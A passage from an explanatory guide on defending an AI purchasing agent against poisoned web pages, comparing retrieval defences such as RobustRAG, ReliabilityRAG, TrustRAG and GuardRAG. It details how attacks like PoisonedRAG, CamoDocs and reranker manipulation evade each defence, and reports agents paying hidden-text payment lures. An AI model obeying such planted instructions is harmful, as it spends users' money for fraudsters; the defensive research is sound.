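5. **Compare errors.** Two pages with the same wrong model number probably have a common origin.

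Copying among honest sites is often easy to detect. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, collected data from 55 stock-price sites and 38 flight-status sites. Eleven of the stock sites had the same layout and nearly the same data because they all used one supplier. Some flight sites displayed a partner's logo, some embedded another site's search form and some forwarded their queries elsewhere. Keeping only one site from each group of copies raised the accuracy of the most common answer about a flight from 86.4% to 92.7%. The gain on the stock sites was smaller, from 90.8% to 92.3%, partly because the main group of copies was fairly accurate.

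Of the ten pages that praise the centrifuge dealer, six repeat phrases from a press release on the dealer's own site. Three are reviews on domains registered in the same week, and they give the same wrong model number. The tenth is a post by a university laboratory that describes an order it placed in March. The agent should treat the six pages as statements by the dealer and the three reviews as one source, probably a hostile one. Only the laboratory's post might be independent, and the agent can ask the laboratory whether the post is real.

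When the signs are mixed on whether pages are independent, the agent should treat them as copies. Mistaking copies for independent sources may lead it to pay a fraudster, which is worse than losing some evidence and perhaps having to look for more.

Counting websites is not enough to tell independent sources from copies. Luo and colleagues proposed provenance tagging as a lightweight defence against their agenda-seeding attack. The defence kept the agents' research as useful as before, but an attacker could bypass it by spreading the bait over several sites.

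### Shared mistakes

Researchers who merge databases have a precise method for comparing errors, called copy detection. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) explain in *Data Fusion* that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the right answer independently but are unlikely to pick the same wrong one by chance.

Suppose, for illustration, that two centrifuge catalogues are each right about 80% of specifications, and that each specification has 50 equally likely wrong values. If the catalogues are independent, they will share the correct value with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the same wrong value with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0008. Now suppose that one catalogue copies 80% of its entries from the other. The probabilities become:

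- same correct value: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, or 1.2 times as high
- same wrong value: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0008 ≈ 0.16, or 200 times as high

One shared mistake is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a dozen shared facts (1.2 to the twelfth power is about 9). *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with ten sources that list the capitals of American states. Two of the sources agree on four capitals, three of them wrong, including New York City as the capital of New York. The chance that these two sources are independent is 0.004%. Two other sources also agree on four capitals, all correct, and the chance that they are independent is 79%.

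The method has to identify wrong answers and copying sources at the same time. In the example, it first gives New York City an 84% chance of being the capital, because three sources list it and they appear reliable. After five rounds, it has detected the copying from other mistakes those sources share, and the chance has fallen to 2%.

An agent can't count on this correction for an invented product. If the attacker owns every page about it, no honest page contradicts the false claims, so the agent can't tell them from shared facts. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the method stops working when sources copy from a good source, since they then share few mistakes. Simple versions of the method also mistake it for direct copying when several sites copy from the same source or one site copies another through an intermediary. An attacker can defeat the comparison more easily by having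 a language model give each page different small errors.

### What no comparison can detect

A patient attacker can register domains months apart, use different names and hosts, and write each review around a different invented customer. If nothing links the reviews, the agent will count them as independent. Better record-keeping only partly helps. Bara points out that people who benefit from appearing independent can hide or falsify the origin of their reports. Even complete and honest records can't rule out a common cause that nobody wrote down, such as two reviewers who both received a specially prepared machine from the dealer.

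The agent therefore does better looking for evidence that the attacker can't write. The value of evidence depends on how much more often an honest dealer could produce it than a fraudster. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of honest dealers and 90% of fraudsters can show ten favourable web pages. Then the pages don't help the agent tell them apart. Suppose also that the centrifuge's manufacturer, if called, would confirm 80% of honest dealers but only 2% of fraudulent ones. A confirmation then multiplies the odds that the dealer is honest by 40. If the agent started with a 20% chance of fraud, the ten pages would leave it at 20%, while a confirmation would cut it to about 0.6%.

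An entry in the official company register is also an independent source, but a weaker one, because a fraudster can register a company or use the name of a real one. It is still harder to fake than another web page.

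## Combining sources that disagree

Nobody can check every fact with an authority such as the manufacturer, so the agent answers most questions from the documents it has fetched, and some of these will conflict. If the agent puts them all in the model's input, the operator can't control how the model resolves the conflict. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that select which documents to rely on before the model gives its final answer.

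Most of these algorithms assume that planted documents are a minority of those retrieved. They can work well when this is true, but when it isn't, some do no better than having no defence.

### One document, one vote

RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, introduced answering from each document separately and then voting. An ordinary RAG system puts all the documents in one input, where a single planted text can include an instruction to ignore the others. In RobustRAG, the model sees only one document each time it answers, so an attacker who plants two of ten documents can change at most two of the ten answers.

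Software then combines the answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. One counts keywords and has the model write a final answer from those that appear in enough of the separate answers. The other averages the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word.

Separating the documents lets RobustRAG mathematically guarantee a bound on the damage that a limited number of planted documents can do, whatever text an attacker puts in them. The guarantee doesn't apply if half or more of the retrieved documents are planted, and it doesn't protect against errors in honest documents.

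The drawback is that a few keywords hold much less information than the documents they came from. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write short biographies with no attack present, and another model scored them out of 100. The biographies averaged 81.0 with an ordinary RAG system and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

### The largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, which shares three authors with RobustRAG, also has the model answer from each document separately. But it uses these answers only to choose which documents the model then reads in full.

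1. **Rank the documents.** The algorithm treats a document near the top of the search results as more reliable than one near the bottom.
2. **Answer from each document.** The model answers the question from one document at a time. Software drops any document that leads to "I don't know".
3. **Test each pair of answers.** A small language model estimates the probability that two answers contradict each other. Anything of at least 50% counts as a contradiction. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
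4. **Draw a graph.** Each document is a point, and a line joins every two documents whose answers contradict each other.
5. **Find the largest set of points with no lines between them.** Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set. For 20 documents, the software can check all of the roughly one million possible sets in milliseconds.
6. **Break ties by rank.** If two sets are equally large, the algorithm compares their highest-ranked documents, then the next highest, and picks the set that is ahead at the first difference.
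7. **Write the answer.** The model answers the question from the documents in the chosen set.

Shen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five documents, two of them corrupted. Two sets of three documents contain no contradictions: documents 1, 2 and 3, and documents 1, 2 and 5. The algorithm chooses documents 1, 2 and 3 because document 3 ranks above document 5.

The table shows this applied to the centrifuge, with invented answers to the question of how long the manufacturer's warranty lasts. Documents 4 and 5 are corrupted.

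| Document | Answer | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two years | 4 |
| 2 | Two years | 4 |
| 3 | Two years, but only if an authorised dealer sold the machine | 4 and 5 |
| 4 (corrupted) | Five years | 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| 5 (corrupted) | Two years, whoever sold the machine | 3 and 4 |

The algorithm easily excludes document 4, which contradicts all the others. Document 5 is more dangerous because it agrees with two of the three honest documents, and its lie would matter to a laboratory considering buying from an unfamiliar dealer. The algorithm excludes it only because it ranks low. If documents 3 and 5 had swapped places, the algorithm would have kept document 5 and dropped document 3, which exposes the lie.

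### What the guarantee requires

The simplest guarantee assumes a perfect contradiction test, which flags every pair of one corrupted and one honest document and never flags two honest ones. The algorithm then selects exactly the honest documents if fewer than half of all documents are corrupted. The honest documents don't contradict each other and make up more than half of the total. Any other contradiction-free set that includes a corrupted document leaves out all the honest ones, so it is smaller.

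The warranty example doesn't meet this condition, even though only two of its five documents are corrupted. The test was right to find document 5 compatible with the honest documents, since "two years" and "two years, whoever sold the machine" don't contradict each other. But the proof requires corrupted documents to contradict honest ones, so each such pair counts as an error.

Shen and colleagues prove a second guarantee for an imperfect test. At most a fifth of the documents may be corrupted, and two error rates have to stay below set limits. With *m* honest documents, the limits are:

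- false contradictions between two honest answers: less than μ / m
- missed contradictions between an honest and a corrupted answer: less than ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. If both limits hold, the chance of selecting any corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

Suppose 4 of 20 documents are corrupted, so m is 16. With μ = ¼ and a very small δ, the test must report false contradictions in fewer than 1.6% of cases and miss real ones in fewer than about 25%. The model that Shen and colleagues used for the test classifies about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. Those scores cover three categories, not just contradiction, so they can't be converted directly into the two error rates, and they don't show that the test meets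 the limits.

The proof also assumes that the test's errors are independent, but an attacker would look for wording that fools the test every time. In simulations with independent errors, the method did better than the guarantee. When the test had a false contradiction rate of 5% and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, corrupted documents rarely entered the chosen set until they made up more than about 30% or 35% of all documents.

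Only documents that address the question count towards these totals. When Shen and colleagues ran Google searches for questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, an average of only 31% of the results contained the correct answer word for word. Ten results may therefore provide only about three votes for the correct answer, and an attacker could match them with three planted pages. A fifth of three is less than one, so the second guarantee wouldn't cover even one planted page.

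### Accuracy and running time

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 500 of these questions with ten documents each, one of them corrupted. The corrupted document contained either a hidden command to give a wrong answer or a false account that supported one. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini answered correctly.

| Method | No attack | Command in top result | Command in last result | False account in top result | False account in last result |
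|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 58.6% | 63.6% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 58.0% | 58.8% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack and did best in every column with an attack. RobustRAG did much better than no defence against hidden commands. But against false accounts it was slightly less accurate than no defence, because discarding information lowered accuracy more than the attack itself did.

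ReliabilityRAG was also more accurate than RobustRAG when several documents were corrupted. Shen and colleagues tested both on news questions with the small model Mistral-7B. They made sure that all ten documents addressed the question, then corrupted the four ranked lowest. ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG.

Generating the separate answers takes most of the extra time. With ten documents and Mistral-7B on one GPU, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The search for the largest set took less than a thousandth of a second.

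Checking every possible set becomes impractical with 50 documents, so the algorithm draws 20 random pairs, favouring higher-ranked documents. The model answers from each pair, and the software looks for the largest set among these 20 answers. If each draw has a 10% chance of picking a corrupted document, a pair is clean with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The probability that at least half of the 20 pairs are clean is then at least 97.9%.

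This version relies heavily on rank. In a test with Mistral-7B, a corrupted document at the bottom of the 50 results reached the final set for 0.8% of questions, while one at the top reached it for 61.4%. The top result has only about a 10% chance of being selected in each draw, but it gains influence when the software drops documents that don't address the question.

Shen and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. If the correct answer is A, the corrupted document leads the model to answer "A or B", which the test rarely treats as a contradiction of A. The top-ranked corrupted document then reached the final set more often, for 72.4% of questions, but accuracy didn't fall because the model usually still answered A. This is reassuring about that attack, but Shen and colleagues did not test another they acknowledge is possible, in which a document appears harmless when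 the model reads it alone and misleads the model when it reads several together.

### Treating agreement as a warning

Other defences treat agreement between documents as a reason for suspicion. TrustRAG, which Huichi Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on the observation that an attacker's documents tend to resemble one another because they all promote the same claim.

TrustRAG uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then groups these points and removes any group that is suspiciously tight. Finally, the language model discards any remaining documents that conflict with what it learned in training. The grouping step assumes that poisoned documents form tight groups, which Shen and colleagues call unrealistic because an attacker can write documents that resemble honest ones.

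Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, use grouping without any extra calls to the language model. Their method retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It then forms groups, using a distance limit that it calculates afresh for each question. Among groups of at least three documents, it removes the one with the highest score:

suspicion = similarity to the question × log(number of documents + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

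The groups were easy to find in the attacks that Jiao and colleagues studied, because the planted documents were closer to one another than to the honest ones in 896 of 900 cases. When the attacker used the PoisonedRAG method to plant five documents per question, the attack's average success rate over six models was 0.8% to 8.0%, depending on the set of questions. GuardRAG also removed 3% to 10% of the honest documents.

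GuardRAG ignores any group of fewer than three documents, so one or two planted pages always get through. Like other similarity filters, it can also flag honest repetition as an attack. If six honest sites rewrote one press release about the centrifuge, GuardRAG might remove them, while ReliabilityRAG might accept them as a strong majority.

### Weighing documents against the model's memory

Astute RAG, by Fei Wang and colleagues (2025), combines the model's own knowledge with the retrieved documents. The model first writes down information from its training that is relevant to the question. It then compares this information with the documents, groups the pieces that agree and chooses the answer that seems most reliable.

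This can help with well-known facts, because an attacker can't edit what the model learned in training. In the test on 500 questions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with Astute RAG fell only from 59.0% to 58.0% when the top result contained a hidden command. But 59.0% was already well below its 66.6% with no defence. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the command reduced accuracy from 62.2% to 9.0%. Under Astute RAG, the model reads the planted text as it selects which information to use, so a weak model may follow the command.

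The approach helps little with the $4,000 centrifuge, because a model has little information about unfamiliar sellers. The model may also reject a correct document that contradicts an old price or warranty from its training data.

### Three layers with the same blind spot

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether three layers of defence together catch what each one misses alone.

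The first layer checks each document separately for repetitive wording, stock phrases such as "verified records", and an exact copy of the user's question, which attackers often include to help the search step find their text. It blocks any document with a suspicion score of at least 0.5.

The second layer gives each remaining document a trust score and drops those below 0.35:

trust = 0.45 × source label + 0.35 × word overlap with the other documents + 0.20 × relevance to the question

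The third layer gives the surviving documents to three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) and accepts an answer if at least two agree. If all three disagree, it discards the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and has the models vote a second time.

Mohanty and colleagues tested a three-layer defence against the original PoisonedRAG texts, with five planted documents for each of 100 questions in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The attack succeeded 79% of the time without a defence and 1% with all three layers. Essentially all of this improvement came from one check in the first layer, which added 0.5 to a document's score if the document contained an exact copy of the question. That was just enough to block it.

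An attacker who knew this could leave the question out. Mohanty and colleagues left it out, gave each document an ordinary title and changed nothing else. All 500 documents passed the first layer. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it succeeded 85% of the time with the full defence and 86% without it.

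The other two layers failed because they judged the retrieved documents as a group. Planted documents share a lot of vocabulary, so they can raise one another's overlap scores above those of genuine documents well before they are a majority. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to happen at 50%, but measured it at 21% for Natural Questions, 25% for HotpotQA and 56% for MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches. Because the limit varies this much, an operator has to measure it on its own documents. The second layer failed even though the experiment labelled the planted documents as poisoned and gave them the lowest source score, which is help that no real system would have.

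The table shows results on Natural Questions when Mohanty and colleagues controlled how many of the five documents were planted. Agreement is the average share of the three models that supported the winning answer.

| Planted documents | Attack success | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 of 5 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 of 5 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 of 5 | 81% | 0.84 |
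| 5 of 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when every document was false. They came from different companies, but they all read the same documents, so their agreement mostly reflected whether the documents were consistent with each other. RobustRAG avoids part of this problem by having the model read documents separately, so a planted document can't influence how the model reads a genuine one.

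The reason the full defence did worse than no defence on Natural Questions is less clear. Mohanty and colleagues blame the third layer for discarding honest documents after a disagreement. In their controlled test, however, it never did this when three or more of the five documents were planted. It did so most often when there was no attack, on 11 of 100 questions, because the models had worded the same fact differently. The panel may also be a cause, since the two other models sometimes outvoted Claude when it was right. With the extra layers, each question also takes up to six model calls instead of one.

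### Attackers who break the assumptions

The TriShieldRAG attack only required leaving out the question. Three other attacks from 2026, which took more effort, tested the remaining defences.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on defences that assume planted documents look alike. The attacker mixes false claims with harmless text on the same subject in each document, then changes some words in the harmless text so that an embedding model places the documents far apart. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over seven defences. RobustRAG barely protected GPT-5.4-mini, with 61.3% of attacks succeeding. The attacker planted ten documents per question, which was often enough to make up half or more of the results.

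These averages come from the question set where the attack worked best. With three open-weight models, the average was 61% to 63% on HotpotQA, 32% to 35% on Natural Questions and about 25% on MS MARCO. The altered words also make parts of the documents read strangely, so a human reviewer might notice.

TrustRAG did much better than the other defences in this test, reducing the attack's success rate to 23.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 8.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Jung and colleagues found that it can make retrieval almost useless. They tested TrustRAG with Llama 3.1 8B on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could know from training. With no attack present, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model scored with no documents.

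Accuracy fell much less on HotpotQA, from 49.1% to 43.7%, partly because the model could answer many of those questions from memory. Changing TrustRAG's threshold didn't solve the problem on NeoQA, where accuracy stayed between 4.3% and 12.6%. Questions about an unfamiliar centrifuge dealer are more like those in NeoQA, so an operator who tests such a filter only on famous facts could badly underestimate how much it reduces accuracy.

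*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also makes planted documents less alike, but by varying their style and reasoning. One of the five documents casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, to make a model given both sides more likely to choose the false one. The table gives average success rates for three open-weight models on 100 HotpotQA questions.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
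|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| RAGuard | 5.7% | 63.7% |
| Astute RAG | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| RobustRAG | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 92.7% | 92.3% |

Two methods share the name RAGuard. The one in the table, by Zirui Cheng and colleagues (2025), retrieves extra documents and removes those with unusual wording or a suspiciously close match to the question. Divide and Doubt gets past these checks most of the time. The other RAGuard filters the retrieved documents and also checks the answer. Mohanty and colleagues warn that such layers don't provide independent protection if both judge the retrieved documents as a group.

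ReliabilityRAG did no better than no defence, even against the older attack. The experimenters planted five documents per question, and the system retrieved only five. When most or all of the retrieved documents are planted, the largest set without contradictions is the attacker's. ReliabilityRAG's guarantees apply only when honest documents are in the majority, so this result doesn't contradict them.

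The third attack targets how documents are ranked. Many RAG systems use a reranker, a model that reads each candidate document together with the question and puts the best ones first. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that an ordinary reranker, not trained to recognise attacks, is a good defence against older ones. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, it reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%.

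Yang and colleagues then wrote documents in the direct, authoritative style that rerankers favour and changed about 1% of the characters to raise the documents' scores further. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time against the reranker alone, 69.2% with RobustRAG added and 48.0% with TrustRAG added. A single planted document still succeeded 58.6% of the time against the reranker alone.

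The two added defences were also slow. The average time per question rose from 2 seconds to 10 with TrustRAG and 15 with RobustRAG.

Yang and colleagues' attack casts doubt on ReliabilityRAG's assumption that a high rank is hard to fake, although they did not test it against ReliabilityRAG. Shen and colleagues used a reranker to order the search results in their experiments. An attacker who can fool the reranker can win ties and gain much more influence over the version that samples from 50 documents. With ten documents, a single poisoned page ranked first would still have to overcome a majority of unpoisoned pages.

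### When planted documents are the majority

In most of these experiments, the attacker knows the exact question and plants at least as many documents as the system retrieves. Attackers seldom have these advantages on the open web, so a false claim about the boiling point of water, for example, would probably appear in only a small minority of documents.

But there are so few honest pages about an obscure dealer that pages repeating a false claim could easily outnumber them. Voting therefore protects the laboratory best on well-documented facts, where it needs the least help. An operator can make a correct result more likely in three ways.

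**Retrieving more documents** helps if more honest documents exist and the search finds them. Mohanty and colleagues calculated that a fast search that missed 28% of the honest passages it should have returned would raise the share of one planted document in a set of five from 20% to 26%. On Natural Questions, the second layer started to favour planted documents at 21%.

Pages that share an origin or an owner aren't independent sources, so the software should first group them and give each group one vote. None of the algorithms in this section does this on its own.

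**Requiring a clear lead.** ReliabilityRAG always chooses a set of documents, even when the evidence is evenly split. If five documents support one answer and five support another, the side with the top search result wins. An operator can avoid this by requiring the leading answer to be far enough ahead to withstand a chosen number of planted votes. Each planted vote may add one vote to the false answer and displace one from the true answer, so withstanding *c* planted votes takes a lead of more than 2*c*. That is at least three votes for one planted vote and at least five for two.

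The ten pages that say the centrifuge dealer delivers on time would lead ten to zero if each had a vote, apparently enough to withstand four planted votes. But once the software groups the pages by origin and leaves out the dealer's own statements, only two votes remain, one for the three suspicious reviews and one for the university laboratory's post. A two-to-zero lead can't withstand even one planted vote, so the agent should decline to answer and tell the manager what it found on each side.

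This rule will often leave the agent without an answer on obscure subjects. With only three honest votes available, the agent could answer only if all three agreed, and then it could withstand just one planted vote. Having no answer is probably acceptable for a question that affects a $4,000 payment, but not for choosing which page to read next, where the agent can continue with a provisional answer.

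### Choosing a method

ReliabilityRAG is probably the best starting point for a purchasing agent, if the software groups related pages first and requires a clear lead. It keeps almost all of the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking, and the operator can see which documents it rejected and why. GuardRAG uses little enough compute to run alongside it as an alarm. If GuardRAG flags the group ReliabilityRAG chose, the pages are either copies or coordinated, and the agent shouldn't rely on them without an outside check.

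In the table, extra model calls are those beyond the one call an undefended system makes. The last column gives suggestions for when an operator should have the agent return no answer.

| Method | Main assumption | Extra model calls | How failure shows | Return no answer when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Fewer than half of the documents are planted | About one per document | Answers lose detail, or the false answer wins the vote | No answer has a clear lead |
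| ReliabilityRAG | Honest documents are the majority, lies contradict them, and rank is hard to fake | One per document, plus a small model to compare pairs | The answer is detailed, consistent and false | A conflicting set is nearly as large, or few documents address the question |
| TrustRAG | Planted documents look alike, and the model knows the subject | A few | Most documents disappear, or varied lies remain | The filter has removed most of the documents |
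| GuardRAG | At least three planted documents form a tight group | None | Honest copies disappear, or one or two planted pages remain | The removed group and the remaining documents give different answers, and few documents remain |
| Astute RAG | The model already knows the subject | A few | Old knowledge overrides a correct document, or a planted text persuades the model | The documents disagree and the model knows nothing about the subject |
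| TriShieldRAG | Planted documents repeat the question or are a small minority | Two to five | Three models agree on a false answer | The models still disagree after the second vote, or all the documents have one origin |

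## Checking the facts behind a transaction

Voting among documents works worst when there are few honest pages, as with an obscure dealer. But a payment depends on only a few facts, and someone other than the seller usually has a record of each. Just before paying, the agent can check those records instead of reading more web pages.

| Fact | A check that avoids the seller's own pages | What the check can miss |
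|---|---|---|
| Seller's identity | Find the company in the official register and call a number from the register or the manufacturer | Without the call, a fraudster using a real company's name |
| Payee account | Have the bank compare the account holder's name with the registered name | An account that the fraudster opened in a matching name |
| Price | Get quotations from other dealers and look at past invoices | A fraudster who charges a normal price |
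| Terms | Ask the manufacturer whether its warranty covers machines from this dealer | A seller who won't honour its own returns policy |
| Existence of the goods | Give the manufacturer the serial number and ask who first bought the machine | A number copied from a machine that the seller doesn't own |

The agent also has to find the checker independently, because a fraudster who invents a dealer can invent the inspection company that the dealer's website recommends. The check has to cover the details on the final order.

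### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every fact behind every purchase would cost more than it saved. A simple rule is to run a check when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the fact is false, L is the loss if the laboratory acts on a false fact, d is the share of false facts that the check catches, and c is the cost of the check, including staff time.

Suppose p is 2%, d is 0.7 and c is $3. The check is worth 0.02 × $4,000 × 0.7 = $56 for the $4,000 centrifuge, so the agent should run it, but only $0.21 for a $15 box of gloves, so it should skip it. The check breaks even when the potential loss is $3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.7), or about $214.

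An operator will rarely know p or d precisely, but a rough guess is enough for a large purchase. The centrifuge check would be worth its cost even if the chance of fraud were only 0.11%. The loss may be less than the purchase price if the card offers refunds, or more if the shop steals the card details.

Many small purchases can depend on one false fact. Suppose 40 laboratories each order a $15 box of gloves every week through the same supplier record, and nobody complains about missing deliveries for three weeks. If the bank account in that record is false, the university loses 40 × 3 × $15 = $1,800, and the check is worth $25.20. The software should therefore add up all the payments that depend on a fact, check the fact once, and check it again if it changes.

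A second check on the same fact is worth less than the first, because passing the first makes fraud less likely. With the values above, the first check on the centrifuge seller is worth $56, the second about $17, the third about $5 and the fourth about $1.50, so at $3 each the agent should run three. This assumes the checks miss different frauds, but two checks that use the same company register will probably miss the same ones.

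The rule also leaves out honest sellers who fail a check. Suppose 5% of them do, and the laboratory then pays its usual dealer $1,500 more. That adds an expected cost of 0.98 × 0.05 × $1,500 = $73.50, which is more than the check is worth. A failed check should therefore lead to a closer look instead of automatic cancellation. Following up each failure with a $20 phone call would add only about $1 to the average cost.

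### Payment lures on live websites

Attackers can stay under a payment threshold by asking for very little. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (covered by Mascellino, 2026) describes a website posing as the documentation for a Python library. The attackers used text hidden from human visitors to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to clear an error. They repeated the demand in the structured data that search engines read, and took payment by card or in cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, a script generated a fake key.

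Zscaler, a security company, ran an agent in a sandbox, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit and sent it to the site. It tested 26 models this way, and four paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. The test doesn't show that the lure earned any money. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were for larger amounts and may have come from earlier scams.

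By the rule above, a $3 loss justifies spending about four cents on a check. Investigating the licence would cost too much, but software can, at almost no cost, refuse any payment for something the user didn't request. An operator could also check a random sample of purchases below the threshold, so that attackers can't rely on small sums going unnoticed.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes a comment in a page's code that gave a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the transfer. Another site had instructions directing agents to a donation page on Stripe, a payment service. Palo Alto Networks also lists unauthorised transactions among the aims of the hidden instructions it found on live websites.

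It is unclear how common such lures are. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched stored copies of public web pages for planted instructions and found harmless pranks, helpful guidance, search-engine manipulation and some malicious attacks. Google notes that many of its early detections were research papers and articles explaining the technique.

Zscaler's second case shows how an outside reference can help an agent reject a fake site. The fake imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text describing it as the authoritative address. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the experimenters also supplied the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied with other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. Only these two models accepted the fake in any condition,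 so the test is weak evidence of how much the reference helps.

### Fact-checking as a defence

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow their method from automated fact-checking, where researchers build software to do some of professional fact-checkers' work. His pipeline has five steps, shown here for the centrifuge.

1. Claim prioritisation. The agent picks the claims worth checking, such as the dealer's claim to be authorised by the manufacturer, and ignores those with little at stake.
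2. Evidence retrieval. It looks for outside evidence on each claim. This can include earlier fact-checks, which are useful because misleading claims often recur.
3. Source criticism. It investigates who is making the claim and who supplied the evidence. The manufacturer's list of dealers deserves more weight than a review site that earns commission.
4. Veracity analysis. It decides whether to believe the claim. The operator needs to set rules in advance for cases where the evidence is missing or contradictory.
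5. Communication. It tells the manager what it concluded and why, so that a person can spot a mistake.

The rule for how much to check belongs in the first step, and Schlichtkrull likewise intends that step to limit the extra time and cost.

He tested the value of the evidence on 60 invented attacks, ten each in charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Each model received a user's task and a misleading document and had to answer yes or no on whether to pass the information on. The table shows how often five of the 19 models answered yes.

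| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini-high | 85.0% | 58.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The source warning helped more than the fact-check for all five models. A source warning casts doubt on the whole document, not just the one claim a fact-check refutes. For a purchase, this suggests checking the seller before the machine's specifications. Shopping was also one of the unprotected models' worst areas. On average, they relayed 98.2% of the attacks about useless products, compared with 71.4% of those about finance.

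The experiment tested only whether models use good evidence when they have it. Schlichtkrull wrote each fact-check and source warning in advance and pasted it into the prompt under a clear label. The models didn't have to decide what to check, find the evidence or judge whether an attacker had planted it, so the first three steps of the pipeline remain untested.

In practice, the evidence will often be missing or wrong. Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify 60–65% of real-world claims. If GPT-4.1 got a correct fact-check that often and otherwise behaved as if it had none, it would pass on about 62% of the attacks instead of 45%. This is a rough estimate, and fact-checks that wrongly supported the attacker could push it higher.

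All 60 cases were attacks, so the experiment didn't test how many honest offers the warnings would make an agent refuse. A model that rejected every document would have scored a perfect 0%, and Llama 3.1 8B's excellent scores may partly reflect a tendency to reject documents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

### Agents that look in the wrong place

The CAIA (Crypto AI Agent) benchmark tests part of what Schlichtkrull's experiment left out. In *When Hallucination Costs Millions*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 178 questions about cryptocurrency, such as where funds had moved or how a project worked. Cryptocurrency suits this test because fraud is common but public ledgers record every transaction, so anyone can verify many of the answers.

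Without tools, the models answered 12% to 28% of the questions correctly. They then received 23 tools, including web search and specialised blockchain data sources, which together could supply every answer. With these, GPT-5 did best, at 67.4%. Sixteen junior analysts with the same access averaged 80%, but they answered only a tenth of the questions, so their average is approximate.

General searches on Google and Twitter made up 55.5% of the models' tool calls, and specialised blockchain tools made up 35.6%. One question asked how many coins people had launched in a month on Pump.fun, a website for creating them. A single request to the data service DefiLlama would have answered it, but no model tried that. They searched the web instead, found old blog posts and social-media speculation, and all 17 got the answer wrong.

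Dai and colleagues blame manipulated web content for many of the errors, but their data support a narrower conclusion. They planted no false pages, and the 55.5% counts web searches, which can be a sensible first step, rather than mistakes. The Pump.fun case does show that an agent with access to an authoritative source may not use it. The purchasing program should therefore itself query the company register and the bank, whatever the agent has found.

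Dai and colleagues also gave the models five attempts at each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 39.3% correctly on its first attempt and 62.4% correctly at least once. The second figure is of little use for payments, because the laboratory may not get its money back after a wrong first attempt.

The main later result on the benchmark comes from Surf, a company that helped create it and sells an AI product for cryptocurrency. Surf says its product performs four times better than ChatGPT and Grok on a benchmark it wrote with Princeton University, evidently CAIA (Fortune, 2025). The comparison can't be with GPT-5's accuracy, which was 27.5% even without tools, because four times that is more than 100%. Surf must have used a weaker model or a different measure, so the result is of little use for judging the gap between its product and the best general models.

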